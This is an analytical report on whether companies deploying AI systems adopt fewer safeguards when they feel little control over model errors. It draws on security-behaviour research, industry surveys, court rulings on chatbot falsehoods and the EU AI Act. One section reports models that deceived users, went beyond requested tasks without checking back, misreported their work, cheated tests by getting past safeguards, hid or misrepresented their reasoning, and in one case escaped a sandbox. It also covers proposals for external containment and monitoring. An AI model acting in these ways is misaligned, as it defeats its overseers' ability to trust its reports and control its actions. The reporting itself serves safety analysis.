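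The perceived rewards of carrying on as before had a strong effect in their analysis. People who saw greater rewards were less motivated to protect themselves and more inclined to respond defensively, as Witte's model describes. A company that gives its AI agents broad access gets such a reward every day, because the agents rarely stop to ask for permission.

These theories fit less well at work. Mou and colleagues found that the links the theory predicts between beliefs, intentions and behaviour were generally stronger in people's private lives. *A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory and Information Security Behaviour* (Sommestad, Karlzén and Hallberg, 2015) found something similar in 28 surveys. Correlations with the perceived threat were 0.08 higher when the threat was to the person rather than to an employer or someone else. Correlations were also 0.05 higher for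 specific precautions than for general ones, and 0.03 higher for voluntary than mandatory behaviour.

Those differences are small, but the largest is relevant to AI because a deployer's staff are mostly protecting their employer and its customers rather than themselves. Alarming them about AI errors may therefore achieve even less than alarming householders about floods. The difference for specific precautions is consistent with Ajzen's advice to ask about the exact behaviour.

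According to Mou and colleagues, intentions predicted behaviour best in workplaces and where people had to comply with rules. An employer can set a deadline and check that an update is installed, which nobody does at home. Suppose a belief's correlation with intention is 0.5 at home and 0.4 at work, and intention's correlation with behaviour is 0.4 at home and 0.5 at work. If the belief affects behaviour only through intention, its correlation with behaviour is 0.2 in both places. Beliefs can therefore predict intentions less well at work without having less effect on behaviour.

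Most of the evidence so far concerns people who decide for themselves or follow their employer's rules. A survey by Lee and Larsen is more relevant to the furniture manager because its subjects, 239 executives of small and medium-sized businesses, decided whether a whole firm would adopt anti-malware software. According to a table of earlier research in Liang et al. (2019), every belief about the threat and about coping with it was significantly related to the decision. Executives who doubted the software or their ability to use it were less inclined to adopt it.

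This survey is about as close as security research comes to answering whether fatalistic deployers go without safeguards, and it suggests that they do. But executives who have already chosen a product have a reason to tell a researcher that it works. Software of this kind also comes ready-made with a vendor's support, whereas the furniture manager may have to work out what her checker should check.

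An experiment by Johnston and Warkentin, listed in the same table, involved 275 university staff and students. Response efficacy, self-efficacy and social influence all increased their intention to adopt anti-spyware software.

The importance of self-efficacy is especially uncertain. Published correlations between self-efficacy and security behaviour range from slightly negative to almost 0.9. Elson, Sasse and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Efficacy and Security Behavior*, point out that researchers define the term differently and study it in very different ways, which makes their results hard to combine. Confidence in spotting a fraudulent email is quite different from confidence in configuring a firewall, so an average over both may not describe either accurately.

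### From intentions to backups

In *What Do Users Have to Fear?*, Boss, Galletta and colleagues (2015) followed people over time to see whether they backed up their files. The researchers' version of Rogers's theory explained 36% of the variation in people's intentions to back up, but intentions alone explained only 13% of the variation in actual backups. Adding frightening messages and earlier data loss as predictors raised that to 20%. These figures come from Bentley University's record of the paper, whose abstract differs from the published one.

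If beliefs affect backups only through intentions, the two shares multiply, and beliefs explain about 5% of the variation in what people do (0.36 × 0.13 ≈ 0.047). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If half the people held the favourable beliefs and half of all the people made backups, about 61% of those with favourable beliefs would do so, compared with 39% of the rest. That difference would matter to a company with thousands of staff, although many individuals would still not act as their beliefs predict.

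Boss and colleagues concluded that security researchers ought to measure behaviour. Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues (2024), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*, replied that the theory was not designed for that. Rogers, who developed the theory, wrote that intentions are the best measure of the motivation to protect oneself. Whether people act on that motivation also depends on things like clear instructions and the opportunity to act.

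Both sides have a point, and for AI safety, behaviour matters most. Health research on the theory often measures only intentions too. Siponen and colleagues counted about 41% of the studies in two large reviews of that research from 2000 as measuring intentions alone.

They also reexamined a second study by Boss and colleagues, in which students could use simulated antivirus software. Students who received a very frightening message were no more likely to use it than those who received a mild one. The average difference was 0.02, which was neither statistically significant nor large enough to matter. Perhaps the message didn't change the students' intentions, or perhaps it did and they didn't follow through. The students also knew they were in an experiment, and might have reacted quite differently to a real virus warning during a working day.

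### When people give up on security

Some computer users sound like fatalists. In 2016, Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues at NIST used the term "security fatigue" for the weariness many people described in interviews about online security. Some felt overwhelmed by passwords and warnings. Some doubted that they could protect their data when large organisations kept failing to, or thought that protecting it was a job for their bank or the online shop. The last two views closely resemble "nobody can" and "it's someone else's business", though the interviews can't show how often such beliefs lead to carelessness.

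Fatigue can also come from the safeguards. An employee who has dismissed forty false warnings this week may well ignore the next one, even if she thinks warnings work in principle. The remedy would be fewer and better warnings, and a lecture on how effective they are could make things worse.

Chenoweth, Gattiker and Corral (2019), in *Adaptive and Maladaptive Coping with an IT Threat*, tested Witte's model on the threat of spyware and found both intentions to use protective software and unhelpful responses. Lowry and colleagues likewise concluded that researchers need models in which people may control either the danger or their fear of it.

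Earlier studies could easily have missed the people who gave up. The table by Liang et al. lists neither Lee and Larsen's survey of executives nor Johnston and Warkentin's experiment as covering emotion-focused coping, which means trying to manage one's feelings about a threat instead of the threat itself. An executive who had decided to stop thinking about viruses would have looked the same in those studies as one who had never worried about them.

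Researchers disagree about how much fear people feel about computer threats. Lowry and colleagues gave fear a central role and found it more important than the perceived threat. Siponen and colleagues doubt that the usual questionnaires capture fear, since agreeing that one is "worried" about losing data may express only mild concern. They cite a brain-imaging study in which security warnings did not activate the regions associated with fear. Lowry and Moody also co-wrote the paper by Boss and colleagues that Siponen and colleagues were criticising, so the disagreement is partly a continuing argument between two groups. If Siponen and colleagues are right, a manager who ignores her chatbot's errors is more likely to be busy with something else than to be avoiding them out of fear.

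### A little control over an imperfect algorithm

Feeling in control can change how much people use a system, even when they have almost no influence over its results. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They had found earlier that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. In the new experiments, people forecast how well students had done on a standardised test and earned more for accuracy. They chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or on those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect.

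Some people had to accept the algorithm's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust the forecasts were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm. About as many people chose it when they could adjust forecasts by only a few points as when the limit was looser, which suggests that they wanted some control and did not much mind how little. Those who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think that the algorithm was better than they were.

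The experimenters randomly assigned who could adjust the forecasts, so the results are evidence of cause and effect, unlike most adoption research. Being able to adjust the forecasts changed how willing people were to rely on the algorithm, even though it was no more accurate for them. However, the experiment tested the use of an algorithm, not safeguards.

In these experiments, people who could adjust the algorithm used it more, and they made more accurate forecasts because the algorithm forecast better than people did. A deployer can't assume that more use will improve accuracy. Suppose a shop's staff give wrong answers in 1% of conversations, and the supplier of its chatbot adds a setting that lets the manager adjust the chatbot's tone but doesn't affect its error rate. She feels more in control and moves 5,000 conversations a month from her staff to the chatbot. If the chatbot is wrong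 0.4% of the time, wrong answers in those conversations fall from 50 to 20. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they rise to 100.

Perceived control could therefore be related to safety in two opposite ways. A manager who believes she can reduce errors has a reason to buy an error-checking tool, while one who merely feels in charge of her chatbot has a reason to give it more to do. Both could give the same answer to a survey question about how much control they have over AI. The companies that were confident about their AI agents' access but hadn't limited it may have been more like the second manager.

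Suppliers have a reason to make customers feel in control, since that feeling sells the product. A setting that changes the tone is also cheaper to build than one that prevents invented policies. The manager can find out which kind she has by running her test questions with the setting on and then off.

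## Do AI deployers who feel less control adopt fewer safeguards?

No published study appears to have tested whether deployers who feel less control over model errors use fewer safeguards. Survey data give little support to fatalism about false answers, the errors people most often call inevitable. The data are ambiguous about AI agents' unintended actions. In several prominent cases in 2026, people who doubted that they could control a model wanted to hold it back or add more safeguards.

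### Why two percentages are not enough

Surveys might report how many companies feel little control over their chatbots' errors and how many have no program to check for errors. Those two totals can't show whether companies that feel less control have fewer safeguards, more, or the same number. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies feel little control and 300 have no such program. All 300 might be among the 400, so that three-quarters of the companies that feel little control lack a program and none of the others do. All 300 might instead be among the 600 that feel in control. Or 30% of each group might lack a program, in which case feeling little control is unrelated to having one.

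If *a*% of companies feel little control and *b*% lack a safeguard, the share with both can range from *a* + *b* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *a* and *b*. These limits are informative only when the percentages are extreme, as in the survey where 94% of security leaders were confident about their agents' access. To learn more, researchers need to cross-tabulate the answers, which IBM has the data to do for its survey of technology leaders.

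A few studies come close to addressing this question. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that software practitioners' responses to the strains of working with AI depended on whether they thought they could control a strain, could reduce it or had to endure it. When the uncertainty became too much, some limited their use of AI, while others carried on and put up with the consequences. This resembles the choice between avoiding a risk and doing nothing about it, but the strains were problems such as distress and fading skills, not model errors.

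*Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies Rogers's protection motivation theory, including response efficacy and self-efficacy, to checking AI output, but it covers students' intentions rather than deployers' actions. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) measured perceived loss of control among about 2,000 employees, but as a possible influence on their use of AI, not on safeguards. An employee's level in the organisation explained only about 1% of the variation in perceived loss of control.

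### Which risks companies leave alone

The consultancy McKinsey has asked companies which AI risks they consider relevant and which they are actively mitigating. Its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the latest survey, which covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, gives the results for 15 risks and labels them 2025. The table shows the ten risks that at least a quarter of respondents considered relevant.

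| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Mitigated ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 78% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| The organisation's reputation | 37% | 29% | 78% |
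| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Misuse of resources | 27% | 18% | 67% |

The ratio for inaccuracy is the highest in the table, but it should be among the lowest if many of these companies had given up on hallucinations. However, "actively mitigating" could mean anything from a well-tested checker to small print telling customers to verify the answers. The respondents also work on AI governance or know it well, so they are probably less fatalistic than most managers and have some reason to report that their company is doing something.

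The ratios don't show what share of the companies worried about a risk are acting on it, because some companies mitigate risks that they don't consider relevant. In the previous survey, 9% were mitigating risks to physical safety, but only 6% considered them relevant. For unintended actions, at least 15% of respondents (44 minus 29) considered the risk relevant but were not mitigating it.

Fatalism is one possible explanation for that gap. Companies have had several years to learn how to catch a chatbot's false answers, but an agent that deletes files or sends payments on its own may seem beyond anyone's control. A manager who thinks so might worry about unintended actions yet do nothing to prevent them.

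Part of this 15-point gap is normal, though. When fewer companies consider a risk relevant, a smaller share of those companies tends to mitigate it, perhaps because limited budgets go to the biggest worries first. A straight line fitted to the other 14 risks predicts that about 36% of companies would be mitigating a risk that 44% consider relevant. The actual figure is 29%, so only about seven of the 15 points are unusual. With 500 respondents, sampling error could account for a few of those.

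Fatalism could explain the remaining points, but so could novelty, missing tools, cost, or a decision to keep agents away from risky work.

Judging by when McKinsey first asked about each risk, the time companies have had to deal with a problem explains little of why unintended actions fall well below the fitted line. McKinsey first asked about both unintended actions and misuse of resources in this survey, but misuse of resources falls only about two points below the line. Explainability, a much older concern, falls about five points below.

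However, many companies may have had few agents to control. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. In it, 40% of those at large organisations and 22% of those at smaller ones said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business. A company that plans to use agents next year may reasonably call their unintended actions a relevant risk before it has any agents that need safeguards.

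In the same survey, 92 respondents counted as "high performers", meaning they credited AI with at least 5% of their company's operating profit and with significant value. Their companies were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions, and much more likely to be working to mitigate unauthorised or unintended actions. This gives some support to the idea that companies add controls as they add agents. But these companies also spend more on AI, which could also explain the pattern.

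Missing tools are a more promising explanation, because a company can't simply buy a product that explains why a model gave an answer, or one that guarantees an agent won't take unintended actions. In McKinsey's trust survey, 36% of respondents named gaps in tools and controls for responsible AI as a main obstacle to fully scaling agents, and 28% named immature vendors.

But some useful controls already exist. Companies have restricted employees' access to sensitive systems for decades and can do the same with agents, yet only about a third of the security leaders in the survey for Cequence described doing so. A manager who says that no tool exists may be right about the one she has in mind but wrong that there are no alternatives. McKinsey's questions can't show whether respondents correctly believe that the tools are inadequate or mistakenly believe that nothing would help.

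Cost must limit what some companies do, but it explains this gap only if controlling agents is unusually expensive or saves unusually little. It could be expensive, since a company may have to change permissions in every system an agent touches. Still, 34% of respondents named resources or budget as an obstacle to scaling agents, while 48% named it as an obstacle to responsible AI measures in general. Larger companies expected to spend much more on such measures, so a breakdown of mitigation by company size would help test the effect of cost. Neither McKinsey's article nor Stanford HAI's chapter includes one.

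Some companies may also deal with unintended actions by not letting agents act. Security and risk concerns were by far the most common obstacle to scaling agents, named by 62% of respondents, and McKinsey suggests that companies lack confidence that they can deploy autonomous systems safely. If McKinsey is right, these companies feel they have little control and respond by avoiding the risk. A company that keeps its agents in a small pilot could easily appear in the table as considering unintended actions relevant but not mitigating them.

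McKinsey could narrow down the possible causes by publishing separate figures for companies that already run agents at scale. If the gap nearly disappeared among them, limited exposure to agents would be the likely cause. If it remained, the cause could still be fatalism, missing tools or cost, and McKinsey would need to ask respondents whether they thought the available controls worked.

### Confidence fell while safeguards spread

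Stanford HAI also compares the survey with one it dates to 2024. Between the two surveys, organisations became less satisfied with how they had responded to AI incidents, and more of them reported taking precautions.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their incident response "excellent" | 28% | 18% |
| Rated it "good" | 39% | 24% |
| Were mitigating inaccuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Had no responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |

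Precautions increased while companies' confidence fell. Other things being equal, this counts against the idea that low confidence strongly discourages safeguards, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

Only organisations that had experienced incidents, about 8% of the sample in both years, appear to have rated their response. The published percentages are consistent with 18 of 64 organisations choosing "excellent" in the first survey and 7 of 38 in the second. With numbers this small, the fall from 28% to 18% could easily be chance. The combined share of "good" and "excellent" ratings fell from 67% to 42%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

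By contrast, the mitigation figures include organisations that had no incidents, which were the great majority. The two trends therefore cover largely different companies. Most of those that adopted safeguards against inaccuracy may have felt as confident as before.

A company's rating of its past incident response also isn't quite the same as its perceived control. A company can be unhappy with how it handled last year's incidents and still be sure that it will do better next time. It may also have rated itself poorly because it had more incidents to handle, since the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. A company that installs monitoring will also notice slow responses that it would once have missed, so a new safeguard can lower its rating.

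The two surveys also had different samples. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier one, which covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. It reports that about 55% of organisations were "investing in reducing inaccuracy", whereas Stanford HAI says they were actively mitigating it. If the survey question also changed between the two surveys, some of the increase to 71% may come from the wording.

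Even if both trends are real, fatalism could be holding some companies back. Suppose fatalists rose from 10% to 20% of companies, while the share mitigating inaccuracy rose from 35% to 50% among fatalists and from 57% to 76% among the rest. Because mitigation became more common in both groups, the overall share would still rise from about 55% to 71%, as it did in the surveys, without revealing that fatalists lagged far behind in both years.

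Growing concern is an obvious possible reason for safeguards becoming more common in such a scenario. The share of respondents who considered inaccuracy relevant rose by 14 percentage points, almost as much as the share mitigating it. The share mitigating cybersecurity risks rose by 8 points, and the share considering them relevant rose by 6. For the other 11 risks in both surveys, mitigation changed much less or fell. Fewer companies were mitigating risks to fairness (22%, down from 29%) and explainability (23%, down from 26%), and fewer considered them relevant. Companies seem to have mitigated risks more as they worried about them more, which we wouldn't expect if worry without confidence led them to give up.

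The share of companies without policies fell, but this is weaker evidence about safeguards, because a policy may require a checker or may only require employees to be careful. An unenforced policy may only make the company overconfident, as the experience of Cequence's security chief suggests.

### The obstacles that companies name

McKinsey also asked respondents about obstacles to responsible AI measures, and they named a little over two each on average.

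| Main obstacle | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

Knowledge gaps, the most common obstacle, are almost the opposite of fatalism. Someone who says her staff lack training presumably thinks trained staff could do something about AI errors. Her problem is low self-efficacy, which training or hiring can remedy. But ignorance can also lead to fatalism in people who have never seen a safeguard work.

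Budget is harder to interpret, because whether a safeguard seems too expensive depends on how much loss a person expects it to prevent. Some of the 48% may expect little from safeguards, while others may lack the money. Researchers could separate the two groups by asking whether respondents would use the safeguard if it were free.

Regulatory uncertainty gives companies a reason to wait rather than give up. A bank may not want to build a review process this year if a new rule will require a different one next year. The uncertainty could also be a convenient excuse, since few people in a company will be blamed for waiting until the law is settled.

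Of the obstacles respondents named, technical limitations come closest to the belief that nothing would work. The share of respondents who named them rose by six percentage points, more than for any other obstacle except knowledge gaps. More companies may doubt safeguards, or more may have used them and learned what they miss. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because mitigation of inaccuracy increased over the same period.

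The answer also covers very different problems. One technical limitation is an old customer database that can't restrict what an agent reads, but the company could replace that database. Another is a model that makes things up whatever its instructions, though even respondents who meant this might have accepted that a checker would catch some of the false statements. So 38% is a poor estimate of the share of fatalists. It isn't a strict upper limit either, because a fatalist could have chosen another answer, such as budget, or none.

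McKinsey's list of obstacles didn't include the belief that safeguards don't work. Almost no respondents chose "other" in 2025, but people rarely think of an answer that a questionnaire doesn't offer. McKinsey could have learned much more about fatalism by including that option.

Unclear responsibility may also matter. McKinsey rates how well developed companies' responsible AI practices are on a four-level scale. Organisations with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8, while those that gave the job to AI governance specialists or to internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6. McKinsey takes this as a reason to assign responsibility explicitly, though companies that care more about AI risks are probably also more likely to create such roles. Only 5% of organisations had no function mainly responsible for AI governance, so unclear responsibility can explain few of the missing safeguards.

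### When doubt led to restraint

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

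*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was also more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that doesn't stop at the first obstacle, but the same persistence can lead it to work around one that somebody put there on purpose.

OpenAI's decision shows doubt about control leading to more caution, but that doubt wasn't fatalism. Suppose a model would bring in $10 million a month and its errors would cost $12 million. A company that thinks nobody can reduce the errors should never release it, or should release it at once if the errors would cost only $8 million. Waiting gains it nothing in either case. A company that expects a few months' work to halve the errors has a reason to wait. OpenAI went on to develop GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating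 rate in Gray Swan's tests in December.

OpenAI may have had other motives. It confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, while the industry was under pressure to take more responsibility for misuse of its models. However, the decision also fits the company's earlier behaviour. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

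Some AI researchers hold views that are much closer to fatalism. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current methods of control would then stop working.

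The sources gave two main reasons for their doubts. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting past a safeguard. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the most advanced models now show less of that reasoning, and some have given misleading accounts of it.

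Some employees thought someone could fix this. Others were unconvinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Even the most pessimistic people in the article therefore wanted to avoid the risk, rather than release the models on the grounds that safety work was pointless. The companies were also debating whether to keep future top models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

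Anthropic has a point about internal use, since a developer that keeps a model for its own research is still deploying it. Withholding the model from sale protects customers more than it protects the developer or the public. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, to unreleased models. A decision not to sell a model should count as restraint only if the company also limits what the model can do internally.

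The article is good evidence that employees can have deep doubts and still want more caution, but it doesn't show how common this is, because employees who want to slow down have more reason to talk to a journalist than those who have quietly given up. The employees with doubts also aren't necessarily the ones making decisions. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety, in which case the employees' doubts might have no effect.

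Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that companies should add safeguards because they can't fully understand their models. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), he points out that engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, as they could trace traditional software's behaviour to particular lines of code. He proposes treating models as "insider risks", the term security departments use for employees and others whose access lets them do harm. Insiders can do harm without malice, by making a mistake or falling under someone else's control.

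Nadella mainly recommends keeping the controls outside the model. The company should decide what the model can reach and which actions it can take. The system should record every meaningful action in a form that people can read and the model can't alter, and an authorised person should be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. Nadella also thinks models should check each other's work, but warns that relying on this alone could leave one system that nobody understands checking another. Several of his measures would still help if a model were deceptive, because they don't depend on the model's account of what it did.

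Nadella thus has low confidence in models and high confidence in containment. His essay supports the prediction that people who doubt prevention will put more effort into limiting damage, but it only offers advice and doesn't show what Microsoft or its customers have done. Microsoft sells software for managing and securing AI, so it stands to gain if companies follow that advice. Some of the researchers Mills describes would also doubt that containment will hold against much more capable models.

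All three cases became public because someone urged or exercised caution. A company that has the same doubts but releases its product anyway has no reason to announce its doubts, so news stories will make doubt seem to lead to restraint more often than it does. Leaders of the volunteer deepfake project discussed a filter and left it out because users could remove it, but this became known in such detail only because researchers asked.

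The leaders of that project also had fewer options than OpenAI because they had already given their code away, while OpenAI could still withhold its model. A company that rents a model can't stop the supplier from releasing it, but the company can refuse to use the model, restrict what it can access and switch it off.

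## What raises perceived control, and what makes deployers act without it?

Deployers probably gain the most confidence in a safeguard by seeing it catch errors in their own system, though the best evidence for this comes from research on health and other personal risks. Courts, regulators and insurers can give deployers reasons to act even if they doubt that a safeguard will work. Such pressure has produced a working safeguard in at least one case. But a deployer that expects a safeguard to fail has a reason to buy the cheapest one that will satisfy an inspector.

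### Showing that errors can be reduced

Error rates from similar organisations, before and after they added a safeguard, might change the furniture manager's mind. She could attribute a bank's success to its forty engineers, but she couldn't explain the success of another shop with a part-time web developer that way. The evidence comes from other fields. In pooled experiments on personal risks, people who came to believe that a remedy worked and that they could use it took more precautions. Just telling people that they could use a remedy made no detectable difference, so showing deployers how a safeguard works will probably help more than describing it in a brochure.

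Figures on a safeguard should cover every shop that tried it. Suppose 50 shops install a checker that does nothing, and each shop's chatbot makes up about 20 policies a month. By chance alone, about 12 of the shops will have at least five fewer made-up policies the next month. If the supplier publishes only those 12 results, the checker will seem to work.

Explaining why one deployment failed and another didn't may also raise perceived control. In the earthquake experiments, people were less fatalistic when they read that only certain buildings had fallen, but those studies measured opinions and didn't involve AI.

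A German case would make a good story of this kind. In April 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, told a user that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but don't have that qualification. The chatbot's next two answers gave them specialist titles that don't exist. The company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no such claims.

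After the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter, Aesthetify immediately switched off its chatbot. The company then had it reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialist status and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. According to the later judgment, the chatbot can no longer make claims about specialist status. A headline about a lying chatbot would suggest that chatbots lie, but another clinic could learn from the full story about two safeguards to try.

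The evidence for practising a shutdown is less direct. In Seligman and Maier's experiments, dogs that could stop the shocks at first did not become passive later, so experience of control may protect against helplessness. A manager's situation is very different, but a drill may also expose practical problems, such as the only engineer with the password being away. Most organisations in ISACA's survey had never run an exercise for AI incidents.

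Giving staff authority, time and tools changes both how much control they have and how much they think they have. In AI, engineers told interviewers that they had no time for responsible AI and that nobody had asked them to work on it, and McKinsey found that responsible AI practices were more developed at companies that had made someone clearly accountable. Research on other technologies also links support with use of the technology. None of this evidence shows how many more safeguards a company would adopt if it gave its staff more authority.

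### False reassurance

All these measures could raise perceived control more than actual control. In Dietvorst's forecasting experiments, people relied more on an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its answers, even if only by a few points. A manager who has watched a good demonstration may likewise give her chatbot more to do.

Small tests can easily make deployers overconfident. Suppose the manager asks her chatbot 300 questions and it invents nothing. A chatbot that invents a policy in 1% of conversations would still pass that test about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. It would then invent about 100 policies in 10,000 conversations. Drills can also mislead if everyone knows in advance when they will happen.

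Showing what a safeguard misses as well as what it catches would be safer. The manager could slip 100 false replies into a copy of the chatbot's output and count how many the checker blocks. If it blocks 60, she has reason both to use it and to keep the cap on refunds.

### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a fixed web page. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

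Aesthetify's defence was much closer to fatalism. When Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, the company argued that its chatbot generated answers autonomously from statistical probabilities and that nobody controlled individual answers. The company also said nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the false answers.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument. It accepted that Aesthetify might not control each answer, but held that the company had enough control over the chatbot as a whole, because it had fixed the problem without difficulty after the warning. The court also held that Aesthetify should have prevented the error before launch, because people considering cosmetic procedures would obviously ask whether the doctors were specialists.

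Aesthetify also argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes. The court replied that many people trust a computer's answers, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had thought its customers didn't trust its answers. The court did not decide whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question.

Leaving the chatbot alone would have been riskier than repairing it quickly, even though the court used the repair against the company, because the court's order allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. The judgment isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

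The court's distinction between controlling each answer and controlling the system also applies to human staff. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that a company should answer for its AI as it would for people hired to do the same work. Employers don't control every sentence their staff say to customers, but they can train and correct them.

The same month, another German court, the Munich regional court, held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. According to Security Management, Google said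 it would appeal and that the "overwhelming majority" of its summaries were accurate.

American law is less settled. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision like the Canadian and Hamm rulings as of June. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements. The ruling only requires Google to defend the case. California has gone further with a 2025 law, AB 316, which bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or argue that others were at fault.

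### Which rules would move a fatalist

The Canadian tribunal required reasonable care. DLA Piper thinks courts may be moving towards strict liability, which would make companies responsible for their chatbots' false statements no matter how careful the companies had been. The choice between these two standards matters a great deal for a manager who thinks safeguards are useless.

Suppose a chatbot's errors cost customers $40,000 a month, and a checker that costs $8,000 a month would prevent half that loss. The table shows how much a manager would expect the checker to save her company each month.

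| Rule | If she expects it to halve the loss | If she thinks it is useless |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays nothing | $0 | $0 |
| The company pays for every loss | $20,000 | $0 |
| The company pays only if it was careless, and having a checker counts as care | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| The company pays a $10,000 monthly fine if it has no checker | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Making the company pay for every loss would not persuade a complete fatalist to buy the checker, though it would give her a strong reason to cap refunds or switch the chatbot off. A duty of care or a fine would persuade her, because she gains from having a checker whether or not it works. But she would gain just as much from a $500 checker that catches nothing if the court or inspector couldn't tell it from one that works.

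### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A chatbot that answers questions about mattresses would not normally count. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text of the duties. A deployer must, among other things:

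- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- suspend use, and inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines;
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them, in the uses listed above.

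The oversight duty resembles the proposal to give staff authority and tools, but a company must comply with it even if its managers expect no benefit.

These duties don't apply yet. For the uses listed above, they were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the regulation moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cobalt notes that separate transparency duties have applied since August 2026.

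Most of the rules do not apply to systems already in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company therefore has some reason to install a hiring system before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes to its design, even if the system needs improving.

The same regulation also weakened a duty on all deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. One reason the European Union gave was the burden on smaller firms. But the change removes some of the pressure on companies to fix gaps in knowledge and training, the obstacle they named most often in McKinsey's survey.

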